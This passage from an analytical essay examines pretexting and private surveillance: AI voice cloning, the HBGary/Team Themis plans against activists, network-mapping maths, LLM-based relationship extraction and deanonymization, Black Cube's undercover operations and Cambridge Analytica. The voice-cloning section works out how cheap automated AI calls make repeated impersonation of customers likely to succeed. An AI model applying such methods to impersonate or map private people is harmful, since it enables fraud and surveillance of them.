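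Thieves can now obtain phone records without talking to the phone company. In 2025 Cameron Wagenius, a former US soldier, admitted to his part in a scheme to hack and extort telecommunications companies. He had already pleaded guilty to two counts of unlawfully transferring confidential phone records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former US Soldier Pleads Guilty*. So the 2007 law still has uses, but asking callers for a password doesn't protect records from someone who steals the database.

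### Cloned voices and automated callers

AI voice cloning imitates a particular person's speech, often from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners real and cloned voices in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025). Listeners judged a clone and the original to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would score 50. These listeners knew that some voices might be fake. A call-centre worker with a queue of customers would presumably do worse, and cloning tools have improved since.

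Voice cloning does the most damage where a voice proves the caller's identity. Some banks let customers identify themselves with a voiceprint, a stored pattern that software compares with the caller's voice. In 2023, journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that it was crazy for banks to still accept voiceprints.

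The FCC's rules rely on checks such as a password or a call to the customer's phone, so a cloned voice doesn't defeat them. It does remove an informal check, the clerk's sense that the caller does not sound like a 74-year-old man. Wagner and the other contractors had to get past that check without voice cloning.

Measurements of actual attacks on call centres are poor. Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices, reported in 2025 that attempts had risen by more than 1,300 percent during 2024, from an average of one a month to seven a day. Those figures are inconsistent, since a 1,300 percent rise is fourteenfold and a rise from one a month to seven a day is about two hundredfold. The better-documented incidents involve impersonating officials to people who know them. In mid-2025 someone used a cloned voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers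 and American politicians. A State Department cable said the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts, which makes it pretexting in the ordinary sense.

Automated calling may matter more than the quality of the voice. Baskins's notes from June 2005 describe the contractors' work as "a time consuming process", and the hours were part of what a client paid for. Suppose that one call in fifty gets past a careless clerk. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

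1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

At five minutes each, those calls would take a person more than eight hours. An AI caller at ten cents a minute would make them for $50. This sharply lowers t, the cost of getting people to talk in the earlier discussion of a file's price, so a firm can afford to try people whose records would never have been worth $600.

Phone companies and banks can respond by counting failures. If the third wrong answer locks the account or sends the customer a text message, the other 97 calls are useless, however convincing the voice is. Calling the customer back on a known number also works however many calls come in, unless that number has been hijacked. Both measures take honest customers some time, so companies tend to offer a way around them for people who have forgotten a password, and an impostor will ask for it.

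Companies are also using AI agents to answer calls. The 2007 Act covers false statements to an *employee* of a phone company, false statements to a customer, false documents, and unauthorised access to accounts over the internet or by hacking. A lie told over the phone to an automated agent does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Identity-theft and computer-crime laws would probably still apply, as they did to Wagner, but a defendant could again argue that the phone-records statute did not cover the conduct.

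## HBGary Federal and the mapping of a client's critics, 2011

In February 2011 hackers published tens of thousands of emails from HBGary Federal, a small computer-security contractor to the US government. The emails showed that the firm and two other contractors had offered to monitor and discredit supporters of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, and critics of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. Unlike Hewlett-Packard's investigators, who had been looking for one leaker, these firms started with whole movements and mapped relationships to work out who mattered in them.

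HBGary Federal's partners were Palantir, which makes software for combining data from many sources, and Berico Technologies, an analysis company with many military veterans. The three companies called themselves Team Themis and dealt with Hunton & Williams, a law firm that represented both the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Bank of America.

### What Team Themis proposed

Berico's deputy director circulated the first pitch on 2 November 2010. Its stated purpose was to collect open-source information on groups that appeared "organized to extort specific concessions through online slander campaigns", according to Emptywheel's *Themis Applies JSOC Techniques to Citizens “Extorting” from Corporate Clients* (2011), a blog post that reproduces parts of the documents. In practice, the targets were unions and liberal campaign groups. The firms modelled their method on a cycle that US special operations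 forces had developed to hunt terrorists.

The price is uncertain. LittleSis, a website that charts links between powerful people, gives $200,000 a month for initial research and $2 million a month for a full campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Government contractors targeted Chamber of Commerce's critics* (2011) reports that people working on the project at one point estimated its total value at $2 million.

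In December a Berico analyst emailed two of the law firm's lawyers a report proposing more aggressive tactics. One was to plant a false document, in the hope that the Chamber's critics would publish it and Team Themis could then expose it as a fake. Another was to create two fake insiders in the activist groups and use them to discredit the groups.

The pitch for Bank of America came after WikiLeaks threatened to release data from inside a large American bank. The ideas included sending WikiLeaks forged documents, attacking its computers to find out who had given it material, and pressuring sympathetic journalists such as Glenn Greenwald, then at Salon. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes the reasoning about these journalists: "most of them if pushed will choose professional preservation over cause".

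### What the firms did

The firms did much less than they proposed. Employees compiled short dossiers on a few activists, with photographs, references to their families and charts of their links to other liberal and labour leaders. Some dossiers gave the wrong address or marital status. The Los Angeles Times found no evidence that the firms had planted a document, placed a fake insider or used secret data.

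The Chamber said it had not paid for the proposals or known about them. The emails are consistent with the first claim, since the firms were still trying to win a contract. The second is less certain, because one email refers to a demonstration that "sold the Chamber", according to the ABA Journal's *E-Mails Suggest Law Firm Considered ‘Dirty-Tricks’ Plan to Discredit Chamber Critics*. But people hoping to win work may exaggerate a client's interest. Raw Story (2011) noted that the emails also do not make clear what happened to the Bank of America plan.

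HBGary Federal's chief executive, Aaron Barr, provoked the hack with a relationship map of his own. According to the podcast Malicious Life, Barr sold $25,000 courses on using social media to gather information about people and told a conference that his techniques had a "100 percent success" rate. In early 2011 he said he had identified the leaders of Anonymous, a loose hacker collective, partly by tracing connections on social media. His programmer had criticised the method. Computerwoche's *Anonymous no more* reports that one of the supposed leaders was an organic gardener in San Francisco who ran a Facebook group where supporters gathered. Barr had discussed giving the man's name to the FBI. Anonymous broke into the company's systems on the weekend of 5 February.

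### Apologies without penalties

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, apologised to the people listed as targets, cut ties with HBGary Federal and put a 26-year-old engineer on leave. Berico also cut ties, and its chief executive, Guy Filippelli, said that two junior analysts had known about the tactics and not told their superiors.

Palantir and Berico both blamed HBGary Federal for the worst ideas, but the emails only partly support this. A Berico analyst had sent the report about the false document. In an article republished by Common Dreams (2011), Greenwald cited emails in which Barr suggested putting pressure on him and the Palantir engineer promptly added the idea to the slides. Greenwald was a target and not a neutral source, but anyone could check the emails he cited.

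Barr resigned on 28 February. The next day more than a dozen House Democrats called for an investigation of the law firm and its contractors, according to Salon's *Democrats call for probe of top D.C. law firm* (2011). On 16 March Representative Hank Johnson asked military officials for the firms' government contracts, and the subcommittee's Republican chairman asked the officials to share the information with all its members, according to ThinkProgress, whose parent organisation was among the Chamber's critics. No prosecution of the firms, no fine and no new law followed.

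Few existing laws applied. Nobody was using the dossiers to decide on a loan or a job, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act did not apply, and the firms used public sources, so they had no need to deceive a phone company. The forgeries and computer attacks might have been crimes if carried out, but the firms only proposed them in slides. The commercial damage was uneven. HBGary Federal had reportedly closed by February 2012, while Palantir had $4.48 billion in revenue in 2025.

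### How a relationship map works

Mathematicians call such a map a graph. Each person or organisation is a node, and each known connection between two of them, such as a shared employer or a phone call, is a link. The simplest measure of a node's importance is its degree, the number of links it has.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two other people. For person v it is

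b(v) = Σ σ(s,t | v) / σ(s,t)

where σ(s,t) is the number of shortest routes between two other people s and t, σ(s,t | v) is the number of those routes that pass through v, and the sum covers every such pair.

Suppose a company wants to build a warehouse and seven people oppose it. Amira, Bruno, Celia and Dario belong to a union branch, Farouk and Gwen belong to a residents' association, and Edith knows people in both.

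| Person | Linked to | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Bruno, Celia, Dario, Edith | 4 | 5 |
| Bruno | Amira, Celia, Edith | 3 | 1.5 |
| Celia | Amira, Bruno, Dario | 3 | 0.5 |
| Dario | Amira, Celia | 2 | 0 |
| Edith | Amira, Bruno, Farouk | 3 | 8 |
| Farouk | Edith, Gwen | 2 | 5 |
| Gwen | Farouk | 1 | 0 |

Amira has the most links, but Edith has the highest betweenness. Every route between the four union members and the two residents runs through Edith, which gives a score of 4 × 2 = 8. Amira scores 5. Dario's routes to Edith, Farouk and Gwen add 3. Celia's routes to the same three people add 1.5, because they count half when Celia can reach them just as quickly through Bruno. Half of the route between Bruno and Dario adds the last 0.5.

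A company that wanted to know who leads the opposition would look at Amira, but to stop the two groups from cooperating it would look at Edith, who may hold no office in either. A map can therefore draw attention to someone no investigator would have thought to open a file on.

### How one wrong match spreads

Before software can count links, it must match the records that refer to the same person, a step called entity resolution or record matching. It can wrongly merge two people into one or split one person into two.

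Suppose Dario and Gwen share the surname Moss, and the software treats the Moss in the union's minutes and the Moss on the residents' petition as one person. This fictitious Moss has links to Amira, Celia and Farouk, which creates a second route between the groups. Although every record about Edith is still correct, her betweenness falls from 8 to 1.5, the same as Amira's and the combined Moss's.

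Splitting one person into two entries does as much damage. If Edith appears under her maiden name in the union's papers and her married name in the residents', the map breaks into two unconnected parts and both of her entries score 0.

Networks of scientists who write papers together show the same effect on a large scale. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) reports that the largest connected group in one set of biology papers contained 0.72 percent of the authors. Matching authors only by surname and first initial increased that share to 49.25 percent. *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011) found that merging namesakes especially distorts the nodes that join clusters, which betweenness is meant to find.

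### Extracting links with language models

Team Themis's analysts had to read their sources to find connections. A large language model can read a court judgment or a news story and list each link as two names and a relation, such as "Farouk, treasurer of, residents' association". This lowers s, the cost of finding and joining records, and makes it practical to map people whom the sources mention only in passing.

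Measurements of accuracy vary widely, mostly because they count different mistakes. Precision is the share of reported links that are right, and recall is the share of real links that the model finds. Measured precision tends to be high. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 50 relationships that a model had extracted between companies and other organisations, and found 45 right in every field. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports faults in only 2.4 percent of 6,014 links. In *LENS* (2026), human checkers found no support for 16.7 percent of company links from a single run of a model, against 8.9 percent when several runs were combined. The samples contained only 30 and 90 links respectively, so the improvement may be due to chance.

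Longer chains are less reliable, even when each link has 90 percent precision. If errors are independent, the chance that all three links in a route are right is 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

Recall is much worse. *FineREX* (Feldman, Meher and Domeniconi, 2026) tested models on 512 short passages from court documents about people smuggling. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model released in 2024, found 15 percent of the links that human annotators had marked, and about half of the links it reported were right. A smaller model trained on such passages found 57 percent, with about the same precision.

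Newer general models also miss a lot. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026) reports GPT-5.2's F1 scores on two standard tests of finding links in text. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. GPT-5.2 scored about 0.30 on DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages. On the news articles in DWIE, it scored 0.71 after simple rules added links implied by those it had found. DocRED's answer key omits many true links, so some correct answers are marked wrong, but the model still scored below 0.30 with a fuller key.

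The lack of a link on an AI-made map is therefore weak evidence that no link exists. In the warehouse example, if the model missed only the link between Edith and Farouk, Edith's betweenness would drop to 0.

Models are also less reliable at identifying what a link means than whether it exists. In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini correctly identified whether a web page described a business relationship 79 percent of the time, but identified the relationship's type and direction correctly only 65 percent of the time. Barr similarly misread what the gardener's real connection to Anonymous supporters meant.

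### Matching names across languages and sites

Language models have improved matching more clearly. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of records that analysts had already judged as the same or different while combining sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. OpenSanctions' rule-based software scored an F1 of 91.3 percent and GPT-4o scored 99.0 percent. The gap is larger than it looks, because answering "same" every time would have scored 87 percent. Among pairs that were really different, the rules wrongly matched about 62 percent and GPT-4o about 4 percent. These were hard cases. For example, the rules gave a match score of 0.98 to two men with the same name on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, despite their different identity numbers and fathers.

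Most of the models' remaining errors involved names written in different alphabets or small discrepancies, such as a date one day off. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested a related problem with 12,200 invented bank customers. Ordinary name-matching software found only 69 percent of sanctioned people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, and a model reviewing its alerts could not catch the rest. Of the sanctioned people the software did flag, three models wrongly cleared 1.5 to 2.2 percent. A simple rule based on birth dates missed none once Huyut excluded 21 faulty test cases, but it sent 298 innocent customers to an investigator, while the most lenient model sent 7. Huyut recommends using the models only after a fixed date check.

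Matching can work even when the records have no name in common. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) matched accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles by what people had written. At 99 percent precision, their method found 45.1 percent of the matches, while an older technique found 0.1 percent. The test used people who had publicly linked their own accounts, with the links removed, so people who try to stay anonymous would probably be harder to find.

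### Who sells the maps

Relationship mapping is an ordinary commercial product. i2, the maker of the charting software Analyst's Notebook, sued Palantir, alleging that it had obtained i2's software by fraud to design competing products. VentureBeat reported that they settled around the time of the Themis scandal. OpenSanctions supplies data on sanctioned people, politicians and their connections for compliance checks, and SalesIntel charts the "buying committee" that decides on a company's purchases. Palantir is also developing AI tools for British police investigators to analyse mobile phone data, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

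From July 2027, an EU regulation will require meaningful human intervention when a bank relies on AI to refuse a customer or end the relationship. The customer will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. The regulation would not help someone like Edith, who is not applying for anything.

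## Black Cube and undercover elicitation

HBGary Federal and its partners proposed planting fake insiders among a client's critics, but there is no evidence that they did it. Black Cube, a private intelligence firm, does similar work professionally. Dan Zorella and Avi Yanus, two former Israeli intelligence officers, founded it in 2010, and its clients are mostly companies and rich individuals involved in disputes. The firm discloses little about its staff except that most have worked for the Israeli state, according to Intelligence Online's *Quels profils recrute Black Cube, le "Mossad privé" du renseignement d'affaires ?* (2026).

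Black Cube's operations tend to follow the same pattern. The firm invents a company, often a foreign investor or consultancy, and an operative approaches the target with a flattering offer, such as a paid speech or a large contract. The offer gives the target a reason to talk at length. Several meetings may follow, usually in hotels or restaurants, and the operative secretly records them. The client's lawyers then take the recordings to court, or someone passes them to the press. The technique combines pretexting with elicitation. A Black Cube operative may have to keep up a false identity with one person for weeks, whereas HP's contractors had to fool a phone company for a few minutes.

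### The work for Harvey Weinstein

In October 2016 the actress Rose McGowan, who was writing a memoir, said on Twitter that the film industry had praised the man who raped her. Many people assumed she meant the producer Harvey Weinstein, who denies raping her. Eleven days after her tweet, the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner hired Black Cube on his behalf "to identify the entities behind the negative campaign" against him and help him stop it. *Complaint* (McGowan, 2019), the lawsuit she later brought, gives the fullest account of what followed. No court ruled on whether that account is true, but press reports and testimony at Weinstein's 2020 trial support parts of it.

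Within days, McGowan alleges, an operative calling herself Anna offered a story about Weinstein to Ben Wallace, a reporter at New York magazine. Wallace met her twice and grew suspicious because she kept pressing him about his sources and wanted to sit unusually close, perhaps to record him. The firm also paid a freelance journalist to phone accusers and reporters. The contract provided for ten interviews a month over four months for $40,000, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Weinstein accused of hiring private spies to silence accusers*. The journalist contacted Annabella Sciorra, an actress who later testified against Weinstein, but she suspected whom he was working for and did not call back.

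In April 2017, a woman calling herself Diana Filip emailed McGowan's literary agent. Filip claimed to work for Reuben Capital Partners, a London wealth manager that was starting an initiative for women in the workplace, and offered McGowan $60,000 to give a speech. They met in Beverly Hills on 12 May and talked for several hours. The next day they spent nearly six hours together, and McGowan read aloud from a manuscript she had shown to nobody. According to McGowan, Filip recorded it all, and Weinstein received more than a hundred pages of transcripts and descriptions of the book.

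Fortune (2017) recounts that when McGowan mentioned talking to a New Yorker reporter, Filip quickly contacted him too. Each conversation could thus also supply the name of the next target. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2018) pointed out that this kind of pressure is much less public than a lawsuit against a newspaper. A reporter who mistakes such an approach for a tip can't respond to it as they could to a lawyer's letter.

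The fees rose as the work went on. McGowan puts the first contract at $200,000 plus bonuses, including $200,000 for ending the "campaign". The Daily Mail's *Harvey Weinstein agreed to pay $1.3 million to ex-Mossad agents* (2017) puts the most Weinstein might have owed at $1.3 million. MPR News' *Weinstein hired agents to investigate and suppress accusations against him* (2017) mentions a $600,000 invoice, a success fee of $300,000 if the New York Times did not publish its article about Weinstein, and $50,000 for the second half of McGowan's book. The firm would have earned the success fee whether or not the article was true, but the Times published it in October 2017.

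### A retired judge in Toronto

In 2014, Catalyst Capital, a Canadian private equity firm, lost the bidding for the phone company Wind Mobile to its rival West Face Capital. West Face paid about $300 million and sold Wind less than two years later for $1.6 billion. Catalyst sued, and Justice Frank Newbould ruled against it in August 2016. Court papers unsealed in 2021 show that in the summer of 2017 Catalyst hired an intermediary, which brought in Black Cube and Psy-Group, a firm better known for online campaigns. The reported offer to Black Cube was up to C$11 million, less than 1 percent of West Face's gain on the sale.

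Newbould had by then left the bench and was working as an arbitrator, which gave a stranger with a dispute an obvious reason to contact him. *Black Cube Testimony Describes Undercover Employee's Recording of Former Judge* (Shalev, 2017) quotes a witness statement by Yanus, the firm's co-founder. An employee posed as a consultant to a Canadian oil company with a patent dispute, met Newbould twice in one day and secretly recorded him. The employee then broke off contact because "we had all the evidence required". The evidence was supposed to show bias, and a source quoted in the National Post said the operative was trying to get the former judge to make offensive remarks.

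Catalyst's lawyers had intended to use Black Cube's material in an appeal court in December 2017 but withdrew it because of newspaper coverage. One of the lawyers called the secret recording "unacceptable and troubling".

### The firm's defence and its recent work

Black Cube maintains that it obeys local law wherever it works and regularly exposes corruption. Its contracts stated that lawyers vetted its methods. This defence has some merit. In an Italian arbitration in 2016 over a claim of about €2 billion, the claimant told undercover operatives that he had agreed to pay the chair of the panel 10 percent of any award. The chair lost the post, and the two sides settled for €60 million. People rarely put a bribe in writing, and it is hard to see how an inquiry without deception would have found this one. But the defence covers only the jobs in which the target turns out to be corrupt, and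 the client picks the target before anyone knows whether that is the case.

Recent cases resemble the Italian one, at least on the surface. In August 2025 Black Cube gave a New Jersey court videos in which current and former executives of Evolution, a Swedish online-gambling company, discussed business in countries that are under sanctions or where gambling is illegal. Black Cube's operatives had posed as investors and casino owners. Videos published in January 2026 showed a senior aide to the president of Cyprus and others discussing cash donations that evaded campaign-finance law. The president's chief of staff resigned, and Black Cube confirmed in April that it had taken part in the operation.

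In Slovenia, shortly before the general election of March 2026, a website published secret recordings in which people linked to the government of Robert Golob appeared to boast to supposed foreign businesspeople about their connections. Slovenia's intelligence agency found that Black Cube representatives, including Zorella, had visited the address of the main opposition party's headquarters in December 2025. The party's leader, Janez Janša, is now prime minister. By late June it was still unclear who had ordered and paid for the operation, as Mladina's *Kaj pa afera Black Cube?* (2026) observed.

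Mladina's *Kaj je s primerom Black Cube?* (2026) reports that five months of police work had produced no visible result by August. According to *Sluga po obisku policije o aferi Black Cube*, on the news site Siol, the head of parliament's oversight commission visited the police and announced that the commission had found nothing irregular that pointed to Black Cube's involvement. She would not say what the police had told the commission. Siol's *Mož iz kroga Roberta Goloba se je srečal s predstavniki podjetja* reports that the head of the state holding company under Golob met the firm's representatives in 2025, so both sides had contact with the firm. In early December Janša called an expanded meeting of the national security council, which also discussed the previous government's cooperation with an Israeli security service. Mladina's *Kaj so v Ljubljani počeli Mosadovi agenti?* (2026) describes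 this as another attempt by Janša to turn the affair on its head.

### Arrests in Bucharest

Black Cube's staff have been prosecuted once, in Romania. In April 2016, police in Bucharest arrested two employees over a campaign against Laura Codruța Kövesi, the country's chief anti-corruption prosecutor, and people close to her. A court convicted them of offences involving harassment and hacking. The company denied wrongdoing and said it was working under a contract from the highest political powers in Bucharest. After the sentencing, it reached an understanding with the authorities, and both employees returned to Israel within months.

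The Romanian convictions were for phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) and harassment, not for using false identities. In most countries, it isn't a crime to lie about your employer in a private conversation. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan looked into the work for Weinstein and took no action. Recording a conversation is riskier because some places require everyone's consent, but a firm can choose where it holds its meetings. In Romania, the employees went to jail and the alleged clients did not. In the HP case, the only prison sentence went to the contractor at the bottom of the chain.

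### McGowan's lawsuit

McGowan sued Weinstein, Black Cube, David Boies of Boies Schiller and others in October 2019 on 11 counts, including racketeering, illegal recording and fraud. In *Rose McGowan v. Harvey Weinstein et al* (2020), Judge Wright let only the two fraud claims go forward at first and allowed her to amend the others. The amended racketeering claims failed in November 2021, and the case ended the following month without a trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge dismisses Rose McGowan’s RICO lawsuit against Harvey Weinstein* (2021). By then, both sides had paid lawyers for two years.

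Part of the difficulty is that fraud law mostly protects money. New York law, for instance, requires a victim to show an actual financial loss, but the target of an elicitation operation usually loses privacy, a secret or a reputation. McGowan had a stronger position than most because she could claim that the deception had hurt sales of her book and made her lose work.

### Uber's investigator and the judge

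A judge in an existing lawsuit has more power than a target who files a new one, as Uber learned in 2016. Spencer Meyer, a conservationist with ties to Yale, had sued Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, for price-fixing in December 2015. Uber's general counsel asked its chief security officer whether they could "find out a little more about this plaintiff". Uber's head of investigations gave the job to Ergo, a private intelligence firm in New York, and asked whether it could describe the work vaguely enough to keep it "discreet from a discovery perspective", meaning hard for Meyer's lawyers to find when they demanded documents. Two of Ergo's managing partners had worked for the CIA and the State Department.

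In *Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, found from emails and testimony that one Ergo investigator had approached 28 acquaintances and colleagues of Meyer and his lawyer, Andrew Schmidt. The investigator told some that he was profiling rising conservation researchers or labour lawyers, and told Meyer's landlord that he was studying how property owners check tenants. He secretly recorded phone calls with eight people. Ergo had promised a report that "highlights all derogatories", but the report was almost entirely positive or neutral. It did note that Meyer might be sensitive to publicity that damaged his reputation.

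Meyer's side learned of the calls within weeks because the people who were called told their friends. They asked Kalanick's outside lawyer, who replied "it is not us", not knowing that this was wrong. According to the hearing transcript in *Appellee's Supplemental Appendix* (2016), the Uber lawyer who checked had been at the company for about two months and did not know that it had a security department, which was in another building. A month later, after Meyer's lawyers threatened to subpoena Ergo, Uber admitted hiring the firm.

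Uber and Ergo then tried to keep their documents secret, relying on the protection for communications with lawyers and for "work product", which is material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected most of this for three reasons:

1. Uber and Kalanick had said that the investigation was meant to find out whether Meyer was a physical threat to staff. Rakoff was "profoundly skeptical", but held them to it. Papers about staff safety are not papers prepared for a lawsuit.
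2. Even if Uber had wanted the material for the lawsuit, Meyer badly needed it and had no other way to get it, having already met with false denials.
3. Secrecy lapses when a communication helps to commit a crime or fraud. Ergo argued that nobody had lost money, so there was no fraud. Rakoff answered that the exception does not require a loss. Otherwise, a client's letter asking a lawyer to help cheat someone would stay secret if the scheme failed.

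Ergo also cited earlier cases in which courts had tolerated investigators who posed as customers to check whether a company was obeying a court order or a demand to stop misusing a trademark. Rakoff found the comparison poor because those investigators were checking for misconduct by the other side, while Ergo was looking for embarrassing facts about someone who had sued its client. In principle, the same distinction separates Black Cube's Italian job from its work for Catalyst, but in practice a client can always say it suspects misconduct, as Catalyst did when it commissioned a search for bias.

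In July 2016 Rakoff barred Uber and Kalanick from using anything Ergo had found, and barred them and Ergo from using deception, unlicensed investigators or illegal recording to investigate anyone in the case. Uber and Kalanick agreed to these orders and to pay Meyer a confidential sum for his legal costs in the matter, so Rakoff never had to decide whether Uber's conduct deserved a fine. For future clients, the greater risk is probably that a court will give their investigators' emails to their opponents, as Rakoff did here.

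Excluding evidence is an effective control only when the client needs to use that evidence in court. Exclusion left Uber with nothing it could use and helped make Black Cube's recording of Newbould of no value to Catalyst. But courts also accept secret recordings when they show real wrongdoing, and Black Cube's recordings helped persuade the High Court in London that a bankrupt Israeli businessman had hidden assets across Europe. Recordings that go to a newspaper or an anonymous website, as in Slovenia, never come before a judge.

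### Lawyers' responsibility for investigators

New York's professional rules forbid lawyers to lie about facts or engage in deceit. They also require lawyers to supervise the non-lawyers they hire, so that they do nothing that would break the rules if a lawyer did it. Rakoff applied these rules to Ergo's investigators. On this reading, a lawyer is responsible for a contractor's deception even if the lawyer never asked how the contractor works.

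Three months after Rakoff's ruling, Boies Schiller signed its first contract with Black Cube for Weinstein. The firm had represented Kalanick and passed on Uber's false denial. Rakoff treated the firm's lawyer as a victim of Uber's carelessness, and other partners may not have known what happened in that case. Still, few law firms in the country had been so close to an example of what hired investigators can do. The arrests in Bucharest had also been public for six months.

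Boies said that he would never have signed if he had known about the tactics, according to ABA Journal's *Did David Boies push ethical boundaries with dual role for Weinstein*. The Independent's *Harvey Weinstein* reported that he also said he had neither chosen Black Cube nor directed its agents. The second statement is a weak defense, because the rule requires supervision.

Boies Schiller was also representing the New York Times in other matters while paying Black Cube to stop a Times story. ABA Journal's *Boies Schiller hired agency to quash Weinstein story* quotes the contract as aiming to "completely stop" the article. Deborah Rhode, a legal ethics scholar at Stanford Law School, thought it inappropriate for a lawyer to hire people to dig up material on a current client. The Times called it "intolerable conduct" and promised to pursue remedies. The harm to Boies was mainly to his reputation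 in the profession, which had been very high.

Law firms matter here because they offer clients secrecy as well as advice. McGowan alleges that in April 2017 another lawyer, Lanny Davis, warned Weinstein that a meeting would not stay privileged unless a Black Cube operative left, and that Weinstein kept the operative in the room. At the 2020 trial, the judge overruled objections about privilege and let a Boies Schiller partner testify that he had signed a contract with Black Cube. The jury did not hear about the $300,000 success fee, as ABA Journal's *Boies Schiller partner testifies at Harvey Weinstein trial* reports. When a reporter outside court asked Weinstein why he had hired Black Cube, he said it was "for days like this."

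The duty of supervision looks like the most promising control, since lawyers commission so much of this work and can lose their licence to practise. But enforcement depends on somebody discovering the misconduct, and a client that hires investigators through its security department or an intermediary, as Catalyst did, may keep its lawyers out of the work.

### Licences and lost clients

Ergo had no private investigator's licence, although New York requires one and unlicensed work there can be a misdemeanour. The firm called this an oversight by a small company and also argued that its work was not really private investigation. Rakoff replied that if inventing stories to get an opponent's friends talking was not private investigation, he did not know what would be. The missing licence made his task easier because it could be shown without proving intent or harm. The lapse embarrassed Ergo,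 but the ruling imposed no penalty for it.

Licensing is a weak control on a firm that works across borders. An operative can fly in for two days, posing as a consultant or an investor, and no regulator will know. Britain, where Black Cube has an office, has been slow to introduce the licences it promised. Even an operative who has proved their identity and met the conditions for a licence can still lie about why they are calling.

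Black Cube apologised in November 2017 for taking the Weinstein job. It tightened its checks on new clients and began sending risky ones to its board. In 2019 Efraim Halevy, a former head of Mossad who advises the firm, said that it no longer accepted political contracts. Intelligence Online's *L'Amérique latine, eldorado des missions d'enquête politique de Black Cube* (2026) reports recent activity in Uruguay that puts that in doubt. Intelligence Online's *Black Cube à l'assaut du monde* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had accused the firm of interference and disinformation. If the Weinstein affair drove clients away, others evidently replaced them. Notoriety may even attract clients who want an investigator willing to do such work.

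### The labour behind each target

The skilled labour and time these operations require explain their rarity better than any of these controls. Black Cube has more than 340 employees, and it favours people born outside Israel, who speak foreign languages well and can more easily pass as someone else. Preparing one identity for one person takes weeks. In McGowan's case, more than five weeks passed between an email and a meeting at a hotel, and the operative had to stay in character through a six-hour conversation about sexual violence.

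McGowan says that Black Cube received a further $50,000 on the day of the first meeting, to pay for the next phase. If that covered only the two meetings, which together lasted perhaps ten hours, the cost was about $5,000 an hour, 20 times what Bankston and Soltani calculated for a team of five FBI agents following someone around the clock. The true ratio is lower, since the money presumably also paid for preparation and travel.

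Ergo ran a cheaper operation, with one investigator working by email and phone under thin cover stories. He made 28 approaches and wrote a report in 15 days. But such cover stories will not persuade anyone to read out an unpublished book, and the more people he contacted, the more likely it became that one of them would tell Meyer.

If an operative spends six weeks on each target, he can manage about eight a year, so a firm with 50 operatives could target roughly 400 people a year worldwide. Meeting targets in person can also expose operatives, and one whose face has been in the news can't easily pose as an investor again. When an undercover man approached a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which studies spyware, the researcher arranged for the Associated Press to catch him in the act. The agency photographed him, and others later identified him as a former Israeli security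 official who had worked on a case linked to Black Cube. The firm denied involvement.

In the earlier formula, t, the cost of getting people to talk, is so large here that free records would barely lower the total price. Clients therefore paid for this work only when a great deal of money or a possible prison sentence depended on the target. The expense protected everyone else from operatives like "Diana Filip", but only while the conversations required a trained person.

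## Cambridge Analytica and persuasion by profile

Black Cube spent weeks on each target, while Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy founded in 2013 as part of the British SCL group, obtained personality scores for about 30 million Americans within a year. The project cost a little over $500,000, or around two cents a person. The company told campaigns that knowing a voter's personality would help them pick the message most likely to work. The evidence that personality can be predicted is a good deal stronger than the evidence that using those predictions changes people's minds.

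### A quiz and its takers' friends

The idea came from psychologists at the University of Cambridge, who had found that the public pages people "liked" on Facebook predicted their personality. They measured personality by the standard five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's decision against Cambridge Analytica, Commissioner Phillips wrote that liking *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, George W. Bush and hip-hop could go with a conservative and conventional personality. The company had gone bankrupt and did not contest the FTC's account, so nobody tested it at a hearing.

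In 2014 SCL made a deal with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the university, partly because he already owned a Facebook app. Facebook had just announced that apps would no longer be able to collect data on their users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. Facebook refused Kogan's request for more time but left his app running.

A survey company paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions, and an app then asked for access to their Facebook data. At first, half refused. The project then promised not to download names or "any other identifiable information", but it collected Facebook user IDs, which link to named profiles. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people in the United States gave access. Through them, the app collected the names, birth dates, locations and likes of 50 to 65 million friends, roughly 200 per participant, without asking those friends.

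Kogan's algorithm compared the quiz takers' answers with their likes to learn which pages went with which traits. It then scored their friends, who had not taken the quiz. The partners matched these profiles to voter rolls by name, date of birth and location, because a campaign could do little with a score it couldn't link to a voter.

### How much a page reveals

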